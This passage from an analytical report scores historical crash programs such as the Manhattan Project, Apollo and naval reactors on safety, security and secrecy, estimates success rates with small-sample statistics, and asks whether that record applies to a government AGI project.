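The Soviet Union also lost secrets without noticing. Around 1960, CIA officers took a Soviet lunar spacecraft from a touring exhibition one night, photographed its parts and returned it by morning. According to the CIA's account, which it later declassified, the Soviets apparently never found out. The craft belonged to the uncrewed program and its engine was missing, so the theft is not enough to judge how well the crewed program protected its work.

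### Security scores

| Program | Security score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb | Missed | The Soviet Union obtained the plutonium bomb's design; against Germany and Japan alone the score would be "met" |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Not tested | The main rival already had the bomb |
| British atomic bomb | Missed | Fuchs passed on its research until 1949 |
| Apollo | No such goal | NASA published much of the work, and protecting it from theft was not a main aim |
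| Soviet crewed space program | Not tested | No known serious attempt to steal its spacecraft designs |
| US synthetic fuels | No such goal | The chemistry was old and no hostile rival needed it |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Not tested | Spies tried, but the program never completed a defense worth copying |
| Swine flu vaccination | No such goal | Officials had no reason to keep the vaccine from other countries |
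| Operation Warp Speed | Partly met | Hackers took some vaccine documents, with no known gain to a rival |
| US naval reactors | Met | No known theft of a reactor design before the Soviet Union had its own |

The failing scores for the two atomic bomb programs are the most certain, but they are not independent, because the same man did much of the damage in both. The naval score is less certain. It would drop to "missed" if it included submarine communications, because of Walker's spying, and it could drop even for reactors alone if an old Soviet file surfaced. The missile defense score is a judgment call, since someone who thinks the research itself was worth protecting could choose "partly met".

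## Whether programs stayed secret

A rival can learn a lot about a program without stealing anything. American satellites photographed the Soviet Moon rocket on its launch pad. A Soviet physicist noticed that scientists in other countries had stopped publishing on uranium, and guessed that those countries were building atomic bombs.

A program can also lose some of its secrets and keep others. A government may want to hide a program's existence, purpose, methods, progress or feasibility (whether anyone can build the technology in a useful time). In 1944 people in Santa Fe knew that the Army was running some kind of scientific project at nearby Los Alamos, but not what it was making.

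### What outsiders knew before Hiroshima

The table shows how well the Manhattan Project had kept each kind of fact secret by August 5, 1945, the day before the United States bombed Hiroshima. The entries for Germany stop at its surrender in May.

| Fact | US public | Germany | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept | Lost |
| Purpose | Mostly kept | Mostly kept | Partly kept | Lost |
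| Methods | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Progress | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Feasibility | Kept | Kept | Kept | Partly kept |

Some 130,000 people worked on the atomic bomb, most without knowing what they were making, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. Newspapers cooperated voluntarily with wartime censorship. In June 1943 Byron Price, who ran the Office of Censorship, asked editors not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing or anything equivalent, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. An alert editor could have guessed from the request that the government was hiding an atomic project.

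The worst press leak came in March 1944, when John Raper of the *Cleveland Press* returned from a vacation in New Mexico and wrote about a "forbidden city". He named Los Alamos and its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. He also reported rumors of huge explosions and a story that Oppenheimer was developing a beam to stop aircraft engines. Censors kept *Time* magazine from following up. General Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, found no sign that Germany or Japan used the article, and attributes part of the project's secrecy to luck.

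Groves worried most about Germany. After the war, British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house. When they heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, at first thought the bomb had nothing to do with uranium. The recordings are imperfect evidence, because some of the ten barely spoke and they may have suspected they were being recorded. A radio message from early 1945 is stronger evidence. German intelligence asked a supposed agent in the United States, whose station the FBI controlled, where the Americans were making heavy water and how laboratories protected workers from neutrons. By then huge reactors at Hanford were making plutonium, and they used graphite instead of heavy water. Wellerstein argues that anyone still asking such basic questions knew very little.

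Groves also used captured German agents to mislead Berlin. His security staff wanted the agents to report that the United States was doing no atomic work. According to his biographer Stan Norris, Groves instead had the agents describe a small university effort and name people who had nothing to do with the project, because he thought the Germans would find that easier to believe.

Japan guessed more, including roughly that the American project existed and what it was for, but it was wrong about the project's progress and feasibility, which mattered far more. A navy committee that met from July 1942 to March 1943 concluded that the United States was probably working on a bomb but that neither it nor Germany could finish one during the war, and then disbanded, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016). When the bomb fell on Hiroshima,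 most of the Japanese military still thought the American work was at the research stage, according to Atomic Archive's *What Happened*.

Soviet spies had reported the British and American effort by the fall of 1941. The physicist Georgy Flerov inferred much the same from scientific journals. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. While serving in the air force, he noticed that nobody abroad was citing the discovery and that foreign journals had stopped publishing papers on uranium. He wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge work on a bomb, though the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says Stalin may never have seen the letter. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, but Flerov's letters are from 1941 and 1942, after the spies' first reports.

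Otto Hahn, the German chemist who discovered fission, also mentioned at Farm Hall that the journals had gone silent, but there is no sign that he or his colleagues had drawn Flerov's conclusion during the war. The United States might have hidden the silence by having its physicists keep publishing harmless papers, but Ord doubts it had a realistic way to avoid the problem.

### What Hiroshima and the Smyth Report revealed

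A government that drops an atomic bomb on a city reveals that such bombs can be built. Before anyone had built one, a government had to spend heavily on a project that might fail. Suppose a bomb program costs $2 billion and a working bomb would be worth $5 billion to the government. If its advisers think the program has a 20 percent chance of success, the expected benefit is $1 billion, which is less than the cost, so the government should decline. Once a rival has used a bomb, the advisers know that the physics works and might raise the chance to 80 percent. The expected benefit is then $4 billion, which exceeds the cost.

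Soviet history broadly fits this argument. In 1944 Kurchatov was still pleading with Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief, for more support, despite all the stolen documents he had. Stalin greatly expanded the program right after Hiroshima. But the war with Germany had also ended by then, which freed people and money, and Hiroshima had shown both that a bomb worked and how valuable it was.

The United States soon published much of the rest itself. On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released a long technical history by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report covered the main ways of enriching uranium and making plutonium but left out the plutonium bomb's implosion design. Groves thought the outline would come out anyway once scientists went home, and an official account let him set a clear limit on what they could discuss. Critics argued that he was protecting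 the wrong things, since a rival who knew which methods worked could work out the details. That was a good argument about countries starting from nothing, but the Soviet Union already knew most of what the report contained and mainly gained confirmation that its spies had been telling the truth.

One deletion may have backfired. In the first edition, Smyth wrote that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. Some of the elements created in a running reactor absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Officials cut the sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September 1945. The Soviet translators said they had worked from the Princeton edition, but in 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed that their version contained the deleted sentence word for word.

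Ord concludes that the deletion alerted Soviet readers to the importance of poisoning. It probably did, but Kramish's evidence proves only that they had seen the deleted sentence somewhere. A reader of Restricted Data, Wellerstein's blog on nuclear secrecy, found that the 1945 British edition kept the sentence, so Soviet readers could have seen it there.

### The Soviet and British bombs

The Soviet Union was careless about hiding its main bomb laboratory from the neighbors, but it hid its progress from the United States much better. When the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov got lost on his first visit to the laboratory, a child told him that it was over the fence, where they were making the atomic bomb. On September 20, 1949, the CIA still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, although the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier.

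The Soviet Union could not hide the test itself. On September 3, five days after the explosion, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. A nuclear explosion creates a mixture of isotopes that decay at different rates, so chemists could tell from the proportions that the dust came from a bomb and roughly when it had exploded. President Truman announced the Soviet test on September 23. The Soviet news agency replied that the country had been doing a lot of blasting for construction and had known the secret of the bomb since 1947.

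Britain mostly hid its bomb from its own politicians. Attlee and a few ministers decided in 1947 to build one and did not tell most of the Cabinet. In May 1948 the defense minister briefly told Parliament that Britain was developing atomic weapons, but refused to give details. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was surprised that Attlee's government had spent about £100 million on the program without Parliament noticing. Churchill announced the coming test in February 1952, eight months before it took place. The government chose when to reveal the program to the public, but the spy Klaus Fuchs had been telling Moscow about it for years.

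### The race to the Moon

In July 1963 a top Soviet scientist told the British astronomer Bernard Lovell that Moscow had no Moon program, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret at Complex J*. This may have been close to the truth. The Soviet leadership did not decree a crewed landing until August 1964, according to *Soviet Decision to go to the Moon* (Siddiqi, 2004), which draws on papers declassified in 2003. But construction of a giant launch site in Kazakhstan had already begun, and an American satellite spotted the first signs of it in 1963.

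By August 1968 American analysts had a photograph of the N1 rocket on its pad and estimated its height at about 335 feet, according to Vick and Day. They had more trouble judging the program's progress. In June 1969 American intelligence agencies reported no evidence of major technical difficulties, although the first N1 had failed in flight that February. The second exploded just after launch in July, and photo analysts noticed the damage about a month later (The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)*).

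The Western public knew far less about the Soviet lunar program than the CIA did. Reason's *The Moon Race Cover-Up* (1979) quotes a 1969 book claiming that the space race "did not, in fact, exist". The CIA could not easily correct such claims without revealing how much its satellites could detect, so American secrecy helped keep the Soviet program hidden. According to Lindroos's *The Soviet Manned Lunar Program*, the Soviet government did not acknowledge the program until August 1989, in the newspaper *Izvestia*.

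NASA chose to run Apollo openly and launched its crews on live television. The law that created the agency required it to share its results as widely as practicable, and a Moon landing had to be public to win prestige. Openness also made problems harder to hide. NASA resisted giving Congress a harshly critical 1965 review of the company that built the Apollo capsule, but a senator asked about it in public a month after the Apollo 1 fire.

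### How Britain hid its codebreaking

Ultra, the intelligence from codebreaking at Bletchley Park, stayed secret from the public far longer than the bomb did. About 10,000 people worked there by the end of the war. Most of the public learned of their success only in 1974, when a former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*.

Ultra stayed secret while commanders acted on it because they could disguise where their information came from. When codebreakers located an enemy convoy, the British often sent a reconnaissance plane for the convoy's crew to see before the attack. German officers investigated their losses several times and blamed spies, radar or bad luck. An atomic bomb, by contrast, could not be used without revealing that it existed. Ultra still leaked to the Soviet Union through John Cairncross, who had told Moscow about Britain's bomb research in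 1941 and later passed on decoded messages while working at Bletchley Park.

### A model of leaks

Large secrets might seem doomed because so many people could reveal them. The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of that risk to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. Suppose *N* people know a secret and each has a small chance *p* of exposing it in any year. If they act independently, the chance that all of them keep it for *t* years is (1 − *p*)ᴺᵗ. When *p* is tiny, this gives

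chance of exposure ≈ 1 − exp(−*Npt*)

For 130,000 people over three years, with a *p* of 4 in a million, *Npt* is 1.56 and the chance of exposure is about 79 percent. Grimes's own formula gives about 70 percent, because he treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the average yearly number of leaks. These quantities are nearly equal for small groups, but his formula breaks down for large ones, giving a secret known to a billion people a 5 percent chance of lasting three years.

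Grimes calculated *p* from three exposed scandals. He assumed that each had a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Value of *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the National Security Agency | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
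| Faulty forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He used the lowest value of *p* to give conspirators the best odds of keeping their secret. With the highest value, the model would predict about 32 exposures of the Manhattan Project a year. One critic, commenting under the paper on the journal's website, objected that nobody could estimate a general value of *p* from three such different cases.

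*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, by another reader (username nmrqip, 2016), identified an error in how the model handled groups that shrink as people die. Some of Grimes's curves showed the chance that a secret had been exposed falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the formula in March. The change does not affect the 79 percent figure, which assumes a constant number of people.

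A more serious problem is that the estimate uses only secrets that came out, three in all, which tends to make *p* too high. Grimes probably erred in the other direction by counting the agency's whole staff as knowing about the surveillance. If only 3,000 people knew, *p* would be ten times as high.

People also do not leak independently, because workers in the same war share the same patriotism and fear of punishment, and one scandal can make many of them willing to talk. Suppose there is an even chance that each person on a project has an 8 in a million chance of leaking each year or that nobody leaks. The average rate is still 4 in a million, but the chance of exposure in the example falls from 79 percent to 48 percent.

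The Manhattan Project fits the model badly for two further reasons. None of the 1,500-odd leaks that FAS described exposed the bomb to the public. A leak usually reveals one fact to a few people, whereas the model treats a single leak as the end of the secret. Most workers also did not know the project's purpose. If only 5,000 people knew it, the predicted chance of exposure over three years would be about 6 percent. The model is most useful for showing how much a program gains by telling fewer people. It leaves out discovery by outsiders, which is how the Soviet test and the N1 became known.

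### When secrecy makes a program less safe

Secrecy can be dangerous when it keeps workers from understanding the hazards they handle. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, later described such a case at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. The Army had not wanted to tell workers there what the material was for. They were storing uranium solutions without knowing that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount of enriched uranium can start a chain reaction in water than in dry metal. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the danger, and he told the officers in charge that the laboratory could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff knew how the material worked. The officers agreed, and engineers redesigned parts of the plant.

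People living near the plants had nobody to argue for them. The public did not learn how much radioactive iodine Hanford had emitted in the 1940s until 1986, when the Energy Department released about 19,000 pages of records. Avoiding local milk would have been a simple way for families to protect their children, but they had no reason to do so at the time.

Secrecy does not always explain a failure to protect people. After the Trinity test, the Army told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded and that gas shells in it might require evacuating some civilians. With this cover story, the Army could have moved families out of the fallout without mentioning an atomic bomb, but it chose not to.

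Governments also hid accidents from people who could have learned from them. The Soviet Union did not admit to the Kyshtym explosion until 1989. Harold Macmillan withheld the full report on the Windscale fire until 1988, partly because he feared Britain would lose American nuclear cooperation. He published a shorter account, and engineers inside the program knew what had gone wrong, so the harm to safety was probably smaller than in the Soviet Union. Secrecy occasionally improved safety. Groves wanted remote sites partly to keep outsiders away, which also meant that fewer people lived close enough for an accident to hurt them.

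### Secrecy scores

A program that announced its existence and purpose and guarded only its technical designs is rated "no such goal" for secrecy, because protecting designs already counts under security.

| Program | Secrecy score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb | Partly met | Germany and Japan learned little, but the Soviet Union learned nearly everything |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Partly met | It hid its progress until the first test, which an American plane detected within a week |
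| British atomic bomb | Partly met | The government controlled what the public knew, but not what Moscow knew |
| Apollo | No such goal | NASA worked in public |
| Soviet crewed space program | Partly met | The public was unsure about the Moon program until 1989, but the CIA saw the rocket |
| US synthetic fuels | No such goal | Congress set the production targets in public |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | No such goal | Reagan announced it on television |
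| Swine flu vaccination | No such goal | Officials needed people to come forward for the vaccine |
| Operation Warp Speed | No such goal | The government publicized its aims and deadlines |
| US naval reactors | No such goal | The Navy publicized *Nautilus* and guarded mainly the reactor's design |

The American score depends on which outsiders matter most. Groves's first concern was Germany, and a scorer who looked only at wartime enemies could raise the score to "met". Someone who considers the Soviet Union the most important rival could lower it to "missed". The missile defense score is also disputable, because the program classified many of its test results.

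## From ten programs to a rate

The table below collects the scores from the case histories. The safety column uses the long horizon, which includes harm that appeared years after the rush to build ended.

| Program | Safety | Security | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb | Partly met: few accidents, but fallout on nearby ranches | Missed: Moscow got the design | Partly met: Germany and Japan learned little, Moscow nearly everything |
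| Soviet atomic bomb | Missed: doses far above its own limit | Not tested: its main rival already had the bomb | Partly met: progress stayed secret until the first test |
| British atomic bomb | Partly met: the Windscale fire | Missed: Fuchs spied until 1949 | Partly met: Parliament knew little, Moscow a lot |
| Apollo | Partly met: three deaths on the ground, none in flight | No such goal: NASA published much of the work | No such goal: NASA worked in public |
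| Soviet crewed space program | Missed: two crews died | Not tested: no known serious attempt at theft | Partly met: the CIA saw the Moon rocket, the public did not |
| US synthetic fuels | Not tested: companies built about 2 percent of the planned capacity | No such goal: the chemistry was old | No such goal: Congress set public targets |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Not tested: it deployed nothing | Not tested: it had no finished defense to copy | No such goal: Reagan announced it on television |
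| Swine flu vaccination | Partly met: it stopped after roughly 400 injuries | No such goal: no reason to withhold the vaccine | No such goal: it needed volunteers |
| Operation Warp Speed | Met: benefits far exceeded harms | Partly met: hackers took some documents | No such goal: it publicized its aims |
| US naval reactors | Met: no known reactor accident | Met: no known theft of a design before the Soviet Union had its own | No such goal: the Navy publicized *Nautilus* |

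The next table gives the totals for each goal.

| Goal | Met | Partly met | Missed | Programs that tested it | Not tested | No such goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Security | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Secrecy | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

That makes sixteen tests and three full successes, two by naval reactors and one by Warp Speed. None of the four programs that tried to stay secret fully met any goal. Secrecy may have made them more dangerous, as it did for the workers at Oak Ridge, but the pattern is weak evidence of this. Eight of the tests were of safety, four in secret programs and four in open ones, and the two full successes were both in open programs. If secrecy made no difference, both would still fall among the open programs about one time in five. The secret programs were also older, and three of the four were building atomic bombs.

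### Estimating a rate from a few cases

The obvious estimate is the number of successes divided by the number of cases, but it works badly when there are few cases. No program in the table fully met its secrecy goal, yet it would be silly to conclude that the chance of doing so is zero. The usual remedy is to add a few imaginary cases to the real ones:

estimated rate = (*k* + *a*) ÷ (*n* + *a* + *b*)

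Here *k* is the number of successes among *n* real cases, *a* is the number of imaginary successes and *b* is the number of imaginary failures. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used one of each (*a* = *b* = 1), which amounts to assuming, before looking at any case, that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The statistician Harold Jeffreys used half of each (*a* = *b* = ½), which treats rates near 0 and 100 percent as likelier than those in the middle. He derived this choice from a rule that gives consistent answers whether one works with probabilities or odds. Both versions assume that all the cases share one underlying rate and that the result of one case does not affect another.

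Suppose a city has opened five tram lines, all of them late. Under Laplace's version, the chance that the next line opens on time is 1 ÷ 7, or 14 percent. Under Jeffreys's, it is 0.5 ÷ 6, or 8 percent. We can also calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be. If each line has a chance *p* of opening on time, the chance that all five are late is (1 − *p*)⁵. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is 45 percent, so statisticians call 45 percent the 95 percent upper limit.

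With only five late lines, one estimate is nearly double the other, and the upper limit is so high that the tram builder could still be fairly punctual and have been unlucky. With 500 late lines, the two estimates would be 0.2 and 0.1 percent and the upper limit would be 0.6 percent, so it would hardly matter which version the city used.

### The estimates

The next table applies the same methods to the ten programs, counting only "met" as a success. The intervals leave out 5 percent at each end, so each upper end is a 95 percent upper limit, like the one for the trams. No program met its secrecy goals, so the interval for secrecy starts at zero.

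| Goal | Successes | Raw share | Laplace | Jeffreys | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2 of 8 | 25% | 30% | 28% | 5% to 60% |
| Security | 1 of 4 | 25% | 33% | 30% | 1% to 75% |
| Secrecy | 0 of 4 | 0% | 17% | 10% | 0% to 53% |

These intervals are very wide. The one for safety is about as wide as the 11 to 61 percent range that participants gave in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, though theirs came from judgment as well as data. The true uncertainty is even greater, because the programs were not a random sample and some of them affected each other.

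The record is still strong evidence against a 90 percent chance that a crash program will fully meet its safety goals, but it is hardly any evidence against a 90 percent chance that one will at least partly meet them. Two of eight programs fully met their goals. If the true rate were 90 percent, the chance of two or fewer successes would be about 1 in 40,000. Six of the eight at least partly met their goals, and a 90 percent rate would produce six or fewer successes 19 percent of the time.

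Four programs had safety, security and secrecy goals: the American, Soviet and British bomb programs and the Soviet crewed space program. None met all three. Each missed at least one outright, so the count stays at zero in four even if "partly met" and "not tested" count as successes. It rises to one in four if the American program's security is judged only against Germany and Japan and "partly met" counts as success.

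Laplace's version gives 17 percent for zero successes in four programs, which is probably too high. His imaginary cases start from an even chance of success, but a project with three independent goals, each with an even chance, would meet all three only one time in eight. Starting from one in eight and keeping the weight of two imaginary cases (*a* = 0.25, *b* = 1.75) gives 4 percent. The upper limit is 53 percent either way, since it uses no imaginary cases. Four programs are too few to establish the rate, so both the 4 and 17 percent estimates mostly reflect the assumed starting chance.

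### Which choices move the answer

Each row below changes one choice and leaves the others as they were. All the figures use Laplace's version.

| Choice | Safety | Security | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: only "met" counts, untested goals drop out, long horizon | 30% | 33% | 17% |
| "Partly met" counts as ½ | 50% | 42% | 50% |
| "Partly met" counts as 1 | 70% | 50% | 83% |
| "Not tested" counts as met | 42% | 56% | 17% |
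| Short horizon for safety | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Without the four borderline programs | 25% | 20% | 17% |
| The three bomb programs count as one | 38% | 40% | 25% |

The safety and secrecy estimates depend most on how "partly met" scores are counted. That choice moves the safety estimate by 40 percentage points and the secrecy estimate by 67. The security estimate depends slightly more on whether untested goals count as met, because three programs have untested security goals and only one has a "partly met" score.

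The right value for "partly met" depends on what the estimate is for, so more data would not settle it. It should count as 0 if the question is whether officials kept their promise, and as 1 if the question is whether a program avoided complete failure. Giving half credit changes the figure from a chance of success to an average grade. All four programs in the secrecy estimate kept some secrets and lost others, but readers could take a figure of 50 percent to mean that programs keep their secrets half the time.

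The safety estimate depends a good deal on when the programs are judged. The American and British bomb programs had both met their safety goals on the day of their first tests. Judging them on that day gives four successes in eight instead of two, which raises the estimate from 30 to 50 percent. The security scores include thefts that came to light decades later, so there is no separate security score for a shorter period.

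Some of the smaller changes come from the formula. Dropping the borderline programs removes the only security success, leaving no successes in three programs, but the estimate is still 20 percent. Treating the three linked bomb programs as one raises the secrecy estimate from 17 to 25 percent, even though there are still no successes, because the formula's imaginary cases count for more when there are only two real ones. Combining them also widens the safety interval to between 6 and 73 percent.

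The safety estimate is lowest, at 25 percent, without the borderline programs. It reaches about 77 percent if "partly met" and "not tested" both count as full successes and the bomb programs share one average score.

Changing one program's score from "met" to "missed", or the reverse, moves the safety estimate by 10 percentage points and the security or secrecy estimate by 17. A strict scorer could lower both Warp Speed and naval reactors to "partly met" on safety, for the reasons given in their case histories. That would leave no full successes among the eight programs scored on safety and lower the safety estimate to 10 percent.

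### How planners do this with better data

Transport planners have a more developed version of the same method, which Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, calls reference class forecasting. A planner finds a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their results, and places the new project in it.

For roads, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI used 172 finished projects. Four fifths of them cost no more than 32 percent over budget. A planner who wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32 percent to the estimate, so a motorway estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million. Planners call this addition an uplift.

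| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

The first recorded use was in October 2004, for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added a quarter for risk and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup applied the rail uplifts to the base cost and estimated that a budget of £357 million had an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80 percent chance. The city later built a different line from parts of two planned ones, so nobody found out how accurate the forecast was.

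The method can work on schedules too. Voth, Moseley and Hawpe (2022), in *Delusions of Success*, studied 116 American weapons programs that began between 1962 and 2012. About three in four reached first operational use late, and the average overrun was 37.6 percent of the planned time. There was no clear trend over the 50 years, which suggests that old programs can still be informative about schedules. An earlier attempt to predict the schedules of 50 missile programs from their technical features found no useful relationship.

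The main example is the Navy's SM-6 missile program, which began in June 2004 and planned to have the missile ready in September 2010. Eighteen earlier missile programs had overrun their schedules by an average of 37.2 percent. Adding that overrun to the SM-6 schedule would have moved the date to about January 2013. The missile was ready in November 2013, so the correction would have removed most of the error.

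*Enhancing Decision Accuracy in DoD Acquisition* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the Defense Department has not made the method part of its formal acquisition policy. Ellis attributes this to the difficulty of finding comparable programs in scattered records, and proposes using AI to assemble the classes. His forecasts for the F-35 fighter and three other programs come close to the final costs. But he produced them by simulation after those costs were known, so they illustrate the idea without providing evidence that it predicts well.

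### What the ten programs lack

The most obvious difference is the number of cases. Flyvbjerg's road class has 172 projects, while only eight programs here tested a safety goal. A planner can see the whole range of overruns in 172 cases, including the rare bad ones, but it is hard to estimate even the average from eight.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles on the method, reports that planners of ordinary projects also struggle to find a class of past projects that is both large and similar to their own. Most of the studies that compared forecasts favored the method, but some did not. A long study of one Danish megaproject found that the method had not improved the cost estimates. For rare types of project, such as nuclear power plants, there may never be enough cases for statistics.

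Cost overrun is also much easier to measure than safety. Two auditors with the same accounts should get nearly the same percentage, but historians could reasonably disagree about whether Apollo met its safety goal. Even cost overrun depends on which baseline is used, though. Ellis reports that the unit cost of a new radar for the B-52 bomber had grown by 0.3 percent against the program's current baseline and by 18 percent against its original one.

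Researchers have also checked Flyvbjerg's method against later projects. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park 2021) covers 39 large British transport projects approved after the government made the method compulsory in 2003. Their budgets were meant to have an even chance of holding, and 62 percent held. In the United States, where planners did not use the method, 53 percent of 68 projects stayed within budgets meant to hold 70 percent of the time. The American shortfall is too large to blame on bad luck. The better-than-even British result could be luck, because if each project had an even chance, at least 24 of the 39 would stay within budget about one time in ten.

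Park also found that the average British overrun fell from 38 percent before the change to 5 percent after it. That comparison is weaker because the earlier figure comes from a Treasury study of 50 large public projects, and Park's own data leave out canceled projects, including many of the worst. Her study still tests forecasts that planners made in advance. Nobody can test the ten-program rates that way until more crash programs have finished and their delayed harms have appeared.

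Who supplies the data also matters. Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from deliberate understatement by sponsors who want funding, and doubts that sponsors who understate deliberately will welcome accurate forecasts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped develop the outside view, told Park that the method can reduce both kinds of error if independent agencies check the results. Some of the favorable evidence in the ten-program count, such as the Manhattan Project's injury rates and the Navy's reactor record, has had no such check.

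Flyvbjerg acknowledges that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that past cases may fail to predict extreme outcomes. Fusion planners have the same difficulty choosing a class, because nobody has built a commercial fusion plant. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), planners of Britain's prototype plant borrow cases from nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport. The ten programs are also a mixed class, so a rate drawn from them needs more caution than one drawn from finished roads.

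Cantarelli and colleagues describe a simulation in which combining a class's record with a model of the project itself gave smaller errors than using either alone. The smaller the class, the more the project's own details should count. The safety estimate of 30 percent is based on ten cases, two of them imaginary, so good evidence about a particular project should be able to change it a lot.

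## Whether the record carries over to AI

The ten programs are useful for forecasting an AGI project only if the project would tend to fail in similar ways. Although a data center contains no plutonium or rocket fuel, people ran all ten programs under pressure, and the case for using their record rests mostly on how people behave under that pressure.

### The case for using the record

Planners tend to underestimate trouble, and believing that their project is unique seems to make this worse. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls this belief uniqueness bias and reports that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than others. Such managers think they have little to learn from other projects. Someone who dismisses the ten programs because AI is different could be making the same mistake. The finding doesn't settle whether the record carries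 over to AI, though, because some projects really are unusual, and unusual projects may also be harder.

Some of the same institutions would probably take part in an AGI project. The Energy Department inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories and now runs Genesis. Poneman (2024), in *Putting [the Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, argues that the department can help develop both AI and the means of governing it. The shared institutions are fairly weak evidence that the record carries over, since the department's safety rules are much stricter than those of 1945.

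The incentives are a better reason to expect repetition. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but Hitler had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). His advisers thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, adds that secrecy let the project's purpose change. Its founders wanted to deter Germany, but by the end most of those in charge assumed the United States would use the bomb whether or not the enemy had one. Scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion about this shift, but nobody in power took them seriously.

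*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that people now use talk of an AI arms race with China to justify abandoning risk analysis methods that American nuclear researchers devised during the Cold War. Those researchers were also working during an arms race, so rivalry doesn't always displace safety work.

### Ord's limited version

Ord makes a more modest claim for history. He compares the history of the atomic bomb to "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", and warns against using it as a map. That history is unusually informative because five major powers tried to build the bomb during the war, so historians can compare which obstacles stopped which countries. But he expects the next technology to involve more companies, and in 2022 he hoped there would be less of an arms race. That seems less likely now that a congressional commission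 has recommended racing to AGI.

On this view, one case is enough to show that a danger is real and worth planning for, even without a success rate. Ord applies this to proposals that would postpone AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. As Hatz summarizes his argument, key ideas would leak even from a project with security as tight as Los Alamos's, rivals would stay close behind, and the leader would have very little time for safety work.

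Most objections to the analogy barely weaken this version, because a warning can be useful even if the two technologies differ in many ways. Hatz points out that the differences can be informative too. If a policy worked for uranium only because uranium is a physical material, it helps to know that before copying the policy for software. But a government can't tell from a list of dangers which one to spend most on. To decide that, it needs at least a rough idea of how often each has occurred.

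### No agreed finish line

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) argues that the Trinity test showed the Manhattan Project had succeeded, whereas researchers don't agree on how they would recognize AGI. It adds that the bomb's designers could rely on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, but nobody understood the principles behind intelligence. A third objection, that AI funding was nowhere near the Manhattan Project's scale, is out of date.

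Companies have since built very capable models without a settled theory of intelligence, so the lack of one is a weaker reason to expect technical failure. It is still a serious problem for safety. Physicists knew roughly how nuclei behave, so they could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but AI developers have no comparable equations for predicting what a new model will do.

A vague goal is not necessarily bad for safety. The naval reactor program has run for more than seventy years without a fixed end point and has one of the best safety records of the ten programs. But a launch date or a first test gives managers an obvious moment to stop and check, and AGI development may not have one. A government could create such moments by requiring a review before each large training run. The objection therefore matters more for safety than for security or secrecy, and it matters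 most for technical success.

### A general-purpose technology in private hands

States developed nuclear technology and kept tight control of it, while private companies drive most AI research. Participants in a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) called this one of the basic differences between the two. According to CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies and the government is trying to catch up.

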